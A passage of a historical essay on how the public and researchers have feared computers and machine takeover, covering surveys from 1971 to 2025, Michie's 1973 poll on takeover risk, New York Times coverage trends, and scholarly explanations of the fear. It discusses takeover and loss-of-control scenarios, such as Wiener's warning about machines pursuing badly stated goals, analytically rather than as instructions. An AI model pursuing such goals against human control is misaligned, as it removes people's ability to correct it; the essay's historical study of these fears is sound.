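David Ahl, founder of the hobbyist magazine Creative Computing, ran a more informal poll between February and July 1975. In *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976), he reported on 843 people in the United States and Germany, about a third of whom had some education or experience in using computers. He wrote that 36 per cent were young people or students, but the magazine's table of results lists 300 adults and 543 young people, so the 36 per cent were evidently the adults.

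Among the adults, 37 per cent agreed that computers dehumanise society and 50 per cent disagreed. Ahl compared this with the 54 per cent who had agreed in the 1971 survey and saw "a rather positive shift in attitude". The shift may have been real, but people who answer a computer magazine's questionnaire probably like computers more than the general public does, and his poll, unlike the 1971 survey, included Germans. The young people in his poll were more pessimistic than the adults. Only 40 per cent thought that computers would create as many jobs as they eliminated, compared with 62.5 per cent of the adults.

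None of the seventeen statements in Creative Computing's *Computers and Society Questionnaire* (1976) is about machines taking control. Ahl called one group of four "Computer Threat to Society". These statements were that nobody can escape the influence of computers, that computer predictions influence elections, that computers treat everyone as a number, and that they isolate the people who use them. The first comes closest, and 92 per cent of the adults agreed with it, but people could agree without believing that computers were in control.

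Later surveys found a similar mix of approval and worry. The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reported a national poll by Louis Harris at the start of 1980. Sixty per cent of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life, and slightly more than half thought they threatened privacy. Younger adults and liberals rated computers more highly than others did. One might have guessed the opposite from Ahl's young people and La Porte and Metlay's strong liberals, though the Californians had been judging cars and atomic bombs as well as automation.

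Perry Morrison's Australian survey, published in 1983, is a partial exception. The Australians were very worried about job losses and dehumanisation, and uneasy about the control computers could have over their lives. Morrison's results suggested that attitudes might have hardened since Lee's study. But nobody had asked Australians the same questions in the 1960s, so the two countries might equally have differed all along.

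### Donald Michie's poll of researchers

Donald Michie put the clearest question about a takeover to computer scientists, at a conference he organised on the social implications of machine intelligence at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, in June 1972. He had worked with Turing and Good at Bletchley Park and by then directed research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh. As Powell (2023) recounts in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, Michie gave the ten participants, all men, the same questionnaire on the first day and the last, asking when machines would reach roughly adult human intelligence, whether human intellectual and cultural life would then be enhanced, unaffected or atrophied, and how great the risk was of an ultimate "take-over".

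Michie later sent the questionnaire to a larger group and published the results in *Nature* in February 1973, in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence took part. Of those who answered the question about takeover, about half thought the risk "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming", according to the passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*.

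Nearly half of these specialists thought there was a serious risk of machines taking over human affairs. That is surprising beside the Canadian figure of 28 per cent of the public who expected computers to take over their personal lives, though the questions are too different to show that experts were more worried than the public. The specialists' answers are still good evidence against the idea, popular with computer makers, that only people who did not understand the machines could imagine a takeover.

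The specialists didn't expect machines to match human intelligence soon. Their answers divided roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that the question offered only five options, so someone who expected 35 years would have had to pick a neighbouring one. Even so, the median answer was 50 years, or about 2022. Two years before the conference, *Life* had reported that a common estimate among researchers was 15 years.

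"Substantial" is also vague, and Michie's question had no time limit. One person might have meant a 10 per cent chance within his children's lifetime, and another a near certainty in a thousand years. Respondents could also judge a risk substantial without being frightened by it. Most of them expected machine intelligence to enhance human culture, so a good many must have been fairly hopeful about the future overall.

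Researchers also had reasons to keep any worries to themselves. At Villa Serbelloni, the participants had discussed losing freedom by transferring decisions to machines, which was Johnson and Kobler's worry, and losing control of systems too complex for people to understand, which was Wiener's. Yet John McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate", and the group ended without committing itself to further work on the subject. Powell thinks this plea was disingenuous and came partly from fear for their funding. If she is right, a questionnaire was more likely than a public statement to reveal what researchers thought. Michie's sample was small, though, and not random.

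### Thirty years of the New York Times

No pollster asked the public the same question about machine control regularly from the 1960s onwards. Researchers have therefore tried to measure changes in newspapers instead. The most thorough attempt is by Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, who collected every article that the New York Times published from January 1986 to the middle of 2016, more than three million in all. (Eric Horvitz had also convened the panel at Asilomar that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion.)

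Fast and Horvitz selected the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left a little over 8,000. Three paid workers, recruited online, read each paragraph and rated on five-point scales how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed, such as better healthcare, lost jobs or people losing control of powerful systems. Fast and Horvitz discarded the irrelevant paragraphs, grouped the rest by article, and calculated what share of each year's AI articles expressed each concern.

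To decide how many of the three workers had to tick a concern before it counted, the researchers checked one concern, military uses of AI, by hand.

| Ticks required | Share of flagged paragraphs that were right | Share of right paragraphs that were flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 59% |
| 3 | 100% | 18% |

Requiring two ticks removed all the mistakes but lost four of every ten genuine cases. Fast and Horvitz accepted a single tick, because some of the concerns were so rare that they could not afford to lose any. The price was that about one flagged paragraph in five did not belong. (The last column is a little flattering, since they hand-checked only paragraphs that at least one worker had ticked, and could not see cases that all three had missed.)

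Optimistic coverage outweighed pessimistic coverage by two or three to one throughout. Articles about AI became rarer after the expert-systems boom collapsed, were rarest in 1995 and multiplied from late 2009. The share of AI articles that expressed a fear of losing control was more than three times as high in the last years of the study as in the late 1980s. When Vinge gave his talk in 1993, his subject was unfashionable both in the newspaper and among researchers. Journalists of the late 1980s had worried more about whether AI would ever work than about losing control of it, and complaints about its lack of progress peaked in 1988.

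The tripling is probably real but rests on few cases. Workers found concern about loss of control in only 231 paragraphs in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, and there were fewer AI articles in the 1980s. A few more or fewer articles in 1986 or 1987 would noticeably change the starting point. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program to recognise the same concern and ran it on five years of posts from Reddit, a large online forum. The concern rose there between 2010 and 2015 much as it had in the newspaper, which gives the finding some support.

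News coverage can be more optimistic than pessimistic and still express a growing fear of losing control. For example, an article that is mostly enthusiastic about AI in medical diagnosis might also mention that some scientists fear losing control. Fast and Horvitz would count it both as optimistic and as expressing that fear.

The study has very little data on the years when people talked of giant brains. For 1956 to 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short abstracts, of which 40 mentioned AI and 247 mentioned robots. The first abstract to mention AI dates from 1977. In the 1950s "robot" usually meant a guided missile, and in the next two decades it often meant a spacecraft. The newspaper did cover thinking machines before 1977. In a 1958 headline it called the perceptron an "Electronic 'Brain'", but a search for "artificial intelligence" or "robot" will not find that headline. Martin's collection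 of headlines about ENIAC covers only 1946 and 1947, so the decades in between remain largely uncounted.

### Comparing then and now

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults about AI. Half were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Fifty-three per cent expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, close to the 55 per cent of Canadians who agreed in 1971 that computers would make people think less.

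Pew's 50 per cent is not directly comparable with the earlier Canadian or Californian figures. It therefore doesn't show that fear has stayed the same for half a century, or that it has more than tripled since 1974, when 14.5 per cent of Californians thought computers had made life worse. La Porte and Metlay asked the Californians about changes that had already happened, whereas Pew asked how people felt about changes still under way. The Canadians had to accept or reject a pessimistic statement, while Pew's respondents could choose whether AI would make things better or worse. Some people will agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads out, so the Canadian method probably exaggerates the worry somewhat. It would also exaggerate hopes, such as the belief that computers would give people more leisure time, which 73 per cent of the Canadians endorsed.

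Small changes in wording can affect survey results far more than sampling error, which is about three percentage points for 1,030 people. In 1975, 92 per cent of adults in Ahl's survey agreed that nobody could escape the influence of computers. In 1971, 28 per cent of Canadians thought that computers would take over their personal lives. A writer could quote the first figure to show that the public was terrified, or the second to show that it was calm.

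Wording does not always change survey answers. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked Americans when machines would reach a high level of intelligence, and got much earlier dates than experts had given. The two surveys defined such intelligence differently, but the researchers doubted that this explained the gap. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that a pilot survey in July 2017 used the experts' definition and got similar answers from the public. Such a test is possible only while people who could answer either version are still available, so nobody can now find out how the Canadians of 1971 would have answered Pew's questions.

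The machines people are asked about have also changed. Most of the people Lee interviewed had never used an "electronic brain machine", and many of the Canadians knew computers mainly from their bills. Someone polled today may have talked to an AI system that morning. Even if a pollster repeated Lee's statements word for word, a change in the number of people who found the machines strange and frightening would be partly due to changes in the machines.

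## How historians and sociologists explain the fear

Surveys can show that people were uneasy about computers, but they are much less useful for finding out why. Historians and sociologists have offered several explanations, though most were developed to explain something slightly different from the fear of a takeover, such as the belief that machines can think, people's feelings about computers in general, or the hope of living for ever inside a computer. They therefore have to be extended somewhat to explain the fear.

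### A myth that researchers helped to build

C. Dianne Martin blamed newspapers for the image of the computer as an awesome thinking machine, and believed that computer scientists had tried to correct it. In *Imagining the thinking machine*, Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore dispute her account of the scientists. They gathered 1,240 articles from Scientific American and about 600 from the British New Scientist, all published from 1950 to 1975, and closely read about a hundred from each magazine. Researchers wrote many of these articles themselves, so reporters were not to blame for the exaggerations in them.

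Writers on AI often borrowed words from other subjects. In 1950 W. Grey Walter suggested that the engineers who designed the great computers had unknowingly copied their own brains. In 1971 New Scientist printed the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" above a report about a robot with a sense of touch. Writers also excused present failures by predicting future successes. A 1960 article suggested that AI might help find a cure for cancer, because cancer could be defined as an error in a control system.

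There were also plenty of sceptics. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in 1951 that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it, the power of Niagara Falls to run it and all the water from the falls to cool it. Natale and Ballatore think such criticism kept the myth alive by attracting attention. They compare AI to parapsychology, a field sustained largely by the continuing dispute between believers and debunkers. Their later chapter, *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI* (2023), applies the same idea to AI's repeated failures and revivals.

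This argument seems impossible to disprove, because if praise and criticism both strengthen a myth, any amount of either will confirm the theory. Controversy does not always sustain interest in an idea. Cold fusion caused a furious dispute in 1989, but most physicists soon lost interest in it. Natale and Ballatore would need to explain why interest in thinking machines lasted longer. One possible explanation is that computers kept improving.

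Natale and Ballatore also study the belief in thinking machines, which many of these writers found exciting. The magazines did print worries about automation and jobs, but Natale and Ballatore do not say how many articles expressed a fear of losing control.

In *What Was Artificial Intelligence?*, Jansen (2022) suggests that researchers promised so much in order to please funders. She studied the manifestos, programme descriptions and interviews in which they explained their work to outsiders, and compares these to corporate mission statements. In her view, talk of a godlike machine with its own destiny also drew attention away from the military, political and economic interests funding the research.

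Money plausibly explains why researchers promised a machine with human intelligence within a few years, but it explains less convincingly why they added that the machine might take over. At Michie's conference in 1972, fear for their funding probably made researchers say less about that danger in public.

### Talking about something else

Sherry Turkle approached the question through interviews. In *Computer as Rorschach* (1980), she compared the computer to the inkblots that psychologists show to patients. A blot suggests many shapes without clearly being any of them, so what a person sees in it reveals something about that person.

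Turkle thought computers worked in a similar way because they are so hard to describe. An aeroplane flies, but there is no equally simple way to say what a computer does. She argued that an engineer who insists a chess program only adds numbers explains its decision to move the queen about as well as "by painting" explains how Picasso created *Guernica*. People therefore describe computers by comparing them to other things, most easily to themselves.

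One of the people she talked to was an airline ticket agent, who first described the computer as a neutral object under its operators' control but later in the conversation spoke of it almost as a person. When the airline could not honour a reservation, the agent told the angry customer that the computer had fouled up. This let her side with the customer without criticising her employer or betraying a colleague.

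Turkle called this use of the computer a smokescreen. Someone who complains that the computer "won't let" him change a booking has stopped asking who made the rule. Similarly, people who blame computers for violating their privacy overlook that organisations did this long before they had computers. On this view, a person who says that machines are taking over may really be complaining about companies and governments that he cannot influence. The Canadian survey of 1971 gives her some support, since the statement that computers would take over people's lives was associated with complaints about unemployment and being treated as a number.

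But people can project confidence onto a computer as easily as fear. Turkle followed 25 college students through their first programming course. About half came to think of every computer as a giant calculator, because the small programs they wrote were easy to control. When she raised the problem of huge programs that nobody fully understands, several answered "garbage in, garbage out" and lost interest. She also surveyed more than a hundred people who had owned home computers for several years, and spent nearly 150 hours interviewing 30 of them. Many were just as dismissive of the problem after thousands of hours of programming. For them, a machine they had built and documented themselves represented a simpler life under their own control.

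The interviews are therefore poor evidence that fear of computers is more irrational than confidence in them. They are also poor evidence of how common the fear was, because the interviewees had built computers at home, which people who are frightened of computers seldom do.

Turkle thought the fear was only partly projection. She wrote that computers, unlike inkblots, are "powerful social actors". Like Weizenbaum, she also worried about old, much-patched programs, which she called autonomous in the limited sense that they were too dangerous to change.

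### The Cold War

The historian Paul Edwards gives a political explanation in "We Defend Every Place", the opening chapter of *The Closed World* (1996). He argues that computers and American Cold War strategy shaped each other. The United States aimed to contain communism everywhere, which required watching the whole world and reacting within minutes. Computers made that seem technically possible and encouraged officials to think of world politics as a system that experts could manage from a control room.

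His first example is Igloo White, an American operation from 1967 to 1972 against the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos. The Air Force scattered thousands of sensors disguised as twigs, plants and animal droppings along the trail. When they detected an engine, body heat or even the smell of urine, a white "worm" appeared on a screen at a windowless centre in Thailand. Computers there worked out its speed and direction, guided jets to the right square of the map and could release the bombs. Sometimes the pilot only had to sit and watch. The whole process usually took no more than five minutes, and in most cases no American saw the target.

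Anyone who read about this knew of a real machine that chose where to drop bombs. Edwards argues more generally that the speed of nuclear war left people no time to decide and forced both sides to rely on plans prepared in advance. Johnson and Kobler had worried about the same thing in 1962. Edwards also connects this history with films such as *Colossus* and *2001*. Tech Monitor's review of the book mentions a false alarm in 1979, when American air-defence computers reported a Soviet missile attack because someone had left a training tape on one of the drives.

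Igloo White is better evidence that people defer to machines than that machines are dangerously intelligent. The guerrillas fooled the sensors with bags of urine and tape recordings of trucks, then used the trail while the bombs fell on empty jungle. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed more than 35,000 trucks. In 1971 a Senate subcommittee pointed out that the Air Force's claims for the previous year greatly exceeded the American embassy's estimate of the total number of trucks in North Vietnam. Officials still considered the operation, which cost about $1 billion a year, a success.

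The Cold War cannot have created the fear, because Butler, Forster and Čapek all wrote before it. The military wasn't solely responsible for the machines either. The Computer History Museum's *Paul Edwards* quotes Edwards as saying that SAGE, the computerised American air-defence system, originated among academic scientists and engineers, although military money and world events spurred it on. The Cold War does explain why the machines in so many later stories control nuclear missiles, which earlier writers couldn't have imagined.

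### Salvation by machine

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) finds that writing about AI follows a much older pattern, that of early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. He identifies three main elements of those beliefs: believers feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies to live in there.

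He finds all three in the popular books of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both men complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. They expect machines to become vastly more intelligent, and people to escape death by copying their minds into computers. They also promise that accurate simulations will resurrect the dead. Neither man bases any of this on God, though Kurzweil openly calls his work a spiritual quest.

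In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci contrasts this with Japan. Shinto allows sacred power to exist in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, so a robot can have a place in the spiritual world without ending the present one. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. In 1928, some people prayed to a golden automaton built to celebrate the new emperor. Geraci thinks a society's religious background affects how readily it accepts robots.

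The contrast is only one comparison between cultures that differ in many other ways. Blessing a factory robot also does not show that the workers were unafraid of it.

A more serious difficulty is that Geraci's main texts express hope, since Moravec and Kurzweil were looking forward to the machines. Their books also came late. Geraci dates Moravec's first publication about copying minds to 1978 and the four principal books to between 1988 and 2005, so none of them can have contributed to fears in the 1960s. The religious pattern was available much earlier, but it fits the early warnings badly. Wiener drew on stories about genies and careless wishes, which are warnings to choose goals carefully and contain no promise of a new world.

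In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) extends the religious reading of hopes about AI to fears of it. Thelot compares the prediction that a superintelligent machine will destroy humanity with a list of failed dates for the end of the world. The comparison fits writers who predicted a date better than it fits Wiener, who gave none.

### False alarm or early warning?

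Two further explanations are more popular with journalists and people interested in AI than with academic historians. One is that the fear was another in a long series of panics about new technology. The other is that the people who expressed it were the first to notice a real problem. Supporters of both explanations cite the same list of people.

Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past alarms over technology, links the AI researchers who are worried today to Wiener and, before him, Butler. It describes an essay Wiener wrote for the New York Times in 1949 that the paper did not print at the time. "The machines will do what we ask them to do," he wrote, "and not what we ought to ask them to do." He also predicted factories without employees and an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty". Pessimists Archive concludes that his prophecies, like Butler's, did not come true.

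That is fair to his prediction of mass unemployment but less fair to his warning about control. Wiener described what would happen if people used fast machines with the wrong goals and could not interfere in time, and years in which those conditions weren't met don't refute a conditional warning. Among the famous forecasters, only Good gave a date that has clearly passed. Turing allowed a thousand years, and Vinge's deadline of 2030 is still to come.

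A list of past panics also tends to leave out alarms that proved justified, so nobody can use it to work out how often such alarms are false. The most extreme warnings are also hard to judge from the historical record, because people might not be free to write about a complete machine takeover if one had already happened. A record without takeovers is therefore partly what we should expect, whether the risk was high or low.

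Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) argue in *AI Risk Skepticism* that the past is weak evidence for dismissing the dangers of AI. They are right, but it is also weak evidence for the warnings, because the people in this history did not reach their views independently. Turing and Wiener both cited Butler, and Vinge cited Good, so their agreement should not be counted as independent confirmation. A reader's comment below the Pessimists Archive article uses the past to support the warnings, claiming that the long history of such concerns suggests they are well founded and that Wiener's generation only underestimated how hard the machines would be to build.

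The better case for foresight rests on what the early writers argued. Wiener's point about goals applies to any machine that is good at achieving a badly stated aim, regardless of how well computers played checkers in 1960. This explains why he was worried, but not why a woman in Montreal thought that a home computer would come between her and her husband.

### Who was afraid, and when?

Few of these writers say exactly who ought to have been most afraid, or in which years. Their explanations nevertheless have different implications.

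| Explanation | Who should be most afraid | When the fear should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Technological myth | Readers of science news, and researchers themselves | When researchers promise the most |
| Projection | People who feel powerless | No particular time |
| Cold War | Citizens of the nuclear powers | About 1960, and again in the early 1980s |
| Religion | People raised on stories of the end of the world | After Moravec and Kurzweil became popular |
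| Recurring panic | People new to computers | Soon after computers appear |
| Foresight | People who understand computers best | As computers become more capable |

The panic explanation fits the early evidence poorly. None of the 36 headlines about ENIAC that Martin lists suggested that the machine might hurt anyone, and the best-known warnings came around 1960, when computers had been in the news for fourteen years. Martin did believe that the image of the thinking machine lost some of its credibility in the early 1970s as computers became common at work, as one would expect of a panic. But the fear of losing control was more common in the New York Times's coverage of AI after 2009, when its readers had used computers for decades, than in the late 1980s. The explanation could be extended so that each new kind of computer sets off a new panic, but it would then fit almost any set of dates.

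Several of the dates fit a Cold War explanation well. Wiener described his nuclear war game at the end of 1959. Johnson and Kobler published their article in November 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis. *WarGames* and *The Terminator* appeared in 1983 and 1984, another tense period. The Cold War cannot easily account for the increase after 2009, or for Turing's talks in 1951, whose arguments did not depend on missiles.

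The idea that researchers' promises caused the fear fits the 1950s and 1960s better than the AI boom of the 1980s. Both Wiener and Michie's worried specialists belong to the earlier period or shortly after. During the boom, journalists worried more about whether AI would work, and Vinge gave his talk in 1993, after the boom had collapsed.

Projection is compatible with any of the dates, so they are no test of it. The Canadian survey is more helpful, but its most frightened and most enthusiastic groups were both outside mainstream employment, where people might well feel powerless. Turkle's theory allows for both fear and enthusiasm, which makes it hard to refute. Testing Geraci's explanation would require similar surveys from Japan and the West, and none of the early surveys described above included Japan.

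The idea that the fear was foresight is strongest as an explanation of who was afraid. About half of the specialists who answered Michie's survey thought the risk of a takeover was substantial or overwhelming. But experts were never united, and the panel of leading researchers that met in 2009 was mostly sceptical. The early fears also did not closely match what the machines could do. Samuel's program was an ordinary checkers player when Wiener used it to argue about nuclear war. Wiener was worried about where his reasoning led, and most of the public had never heard that reasoning.

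### Reading new ideas into old texts

Both the panic and the foresight readings make the past look more like the present than it was. Pessimists Archive, for example, mistakenly treats cybernetics and AI as one subject when it introduces Wiener as a pioneer of "Artificial Intelligence, or as he called it 'Cybernetics'". Cybernetics also covered animals, and John McCarthy and his colleagues chose the name artificial intelligence for a project of their own. Equating the two makes the argument between Wiener and Samuel look like an early version of a 2023 social media quarrel.

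Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, write that people first used "singularity" for the point at which exponential progress approaches something like a vertical limit. They then quote Ulam's 1958 sentence, which describes accelerating progress but mentions neither an exponential curve nor a vertical limit.

Fisher and Severini also look further back, to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 he noticed how regularly coal output doubled and proposed a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Like Vinge, Adams extended a trend until it broke down, but he extrapolated from coal, and his law did not require an intelligent machine.

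One way to catch this error is to ask whether the modern word adds anything to the old one. Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "docile", but a docile machine only has to obey, and Wiener had shown how much harm an obedient machine could do. A modern reader might translate "docile" as "aligned", the current term for an AI system whose goals match what people want, and so credit Good with a solution he didn't propose.

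Refusing every comparison because the vocabulary has changed would be just as wrong. Readers today can understand Wiener's 1949 sentence about what people ask for and what they ought to ask for without having its terms explained.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Explaining why people believe something does not show that they are wrong. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci writes that the connections between religious and robotic prophecies "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He then notes that Moravec and Kurzweil point to real technical achievements. A critic needs to examine those achievements, because whether Kurzweil got his hopes from the Book of Revelation or from engineering journals does not determine whether he is right about computers.

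The origin of a belief can still affect how much weight to give the believer. If a man predicts rain every morning, we can ignore his forecast because it gives us no information about the weather, but it may still rain.

Tracing the fear to its origins does not refute it, since reassuring beliefs about computers can be traced in the same way. IBM's sales executives liked to call the computer a moron because it helped them sell computers, and Turkle's students trusted computers because their own programs were short.

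Natale and Ballatore avoid this mistake by following the sociologist David Bloor, who held that scholars should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. They also quote the media scholar Vincent Mosco, who says myths "are not true or false, but living or dead". They use "myth" for any widespread and influential story about a technology, whether true or false.

Fisher and Severini come closer to judging the beliefs themselves. They argue that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it are divided more by their views of history than by technical facts. The two sides disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technical progress will keep to its present course. Vinge, for instance, wrote in 1983 that nobody could yet predict how the singularity would come about, but that this did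 not matter. Kurzweil concedes that each individual technology eventually stops improving, but claims that a new one always takes over, and he traces this pattern back to the Big Bang. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is more cautious. He says the outcome depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being possible, and he thinks both likely but not certain.

They are right that detailed knowledge of today's systems cannot show what will happen in several decades. But they go too far in calling these disagreements "subjective". Von Foerster and his critics also had different views of history, and data on the birth rate later resolved their disagreement.

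*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) suggests that much of the present dispute is also about matters of fact. The study used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular podcast into steps. Among the conclusions about whether AI threatens human survival, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, is not worried, while Roman Yampolskiy is. They agree about what the technology can do now, and both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast machines will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

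Guests on one podcast do not represent everyone, and language models can misread an argument, though two people checked the results for thirty of the speakers. Still, Wiener and Samuel's dispute over the checkers program followed a similar pattern.

Koçak and her colleagues deliberately do not say why the speakers hold their views. Fisher and Severini quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, as saying that he worries about human extinction because he is "mildly depressed". His mood may well explain why he worries more than LeCun does, but it has no bearing on whether people could recover if a machine went wrong.
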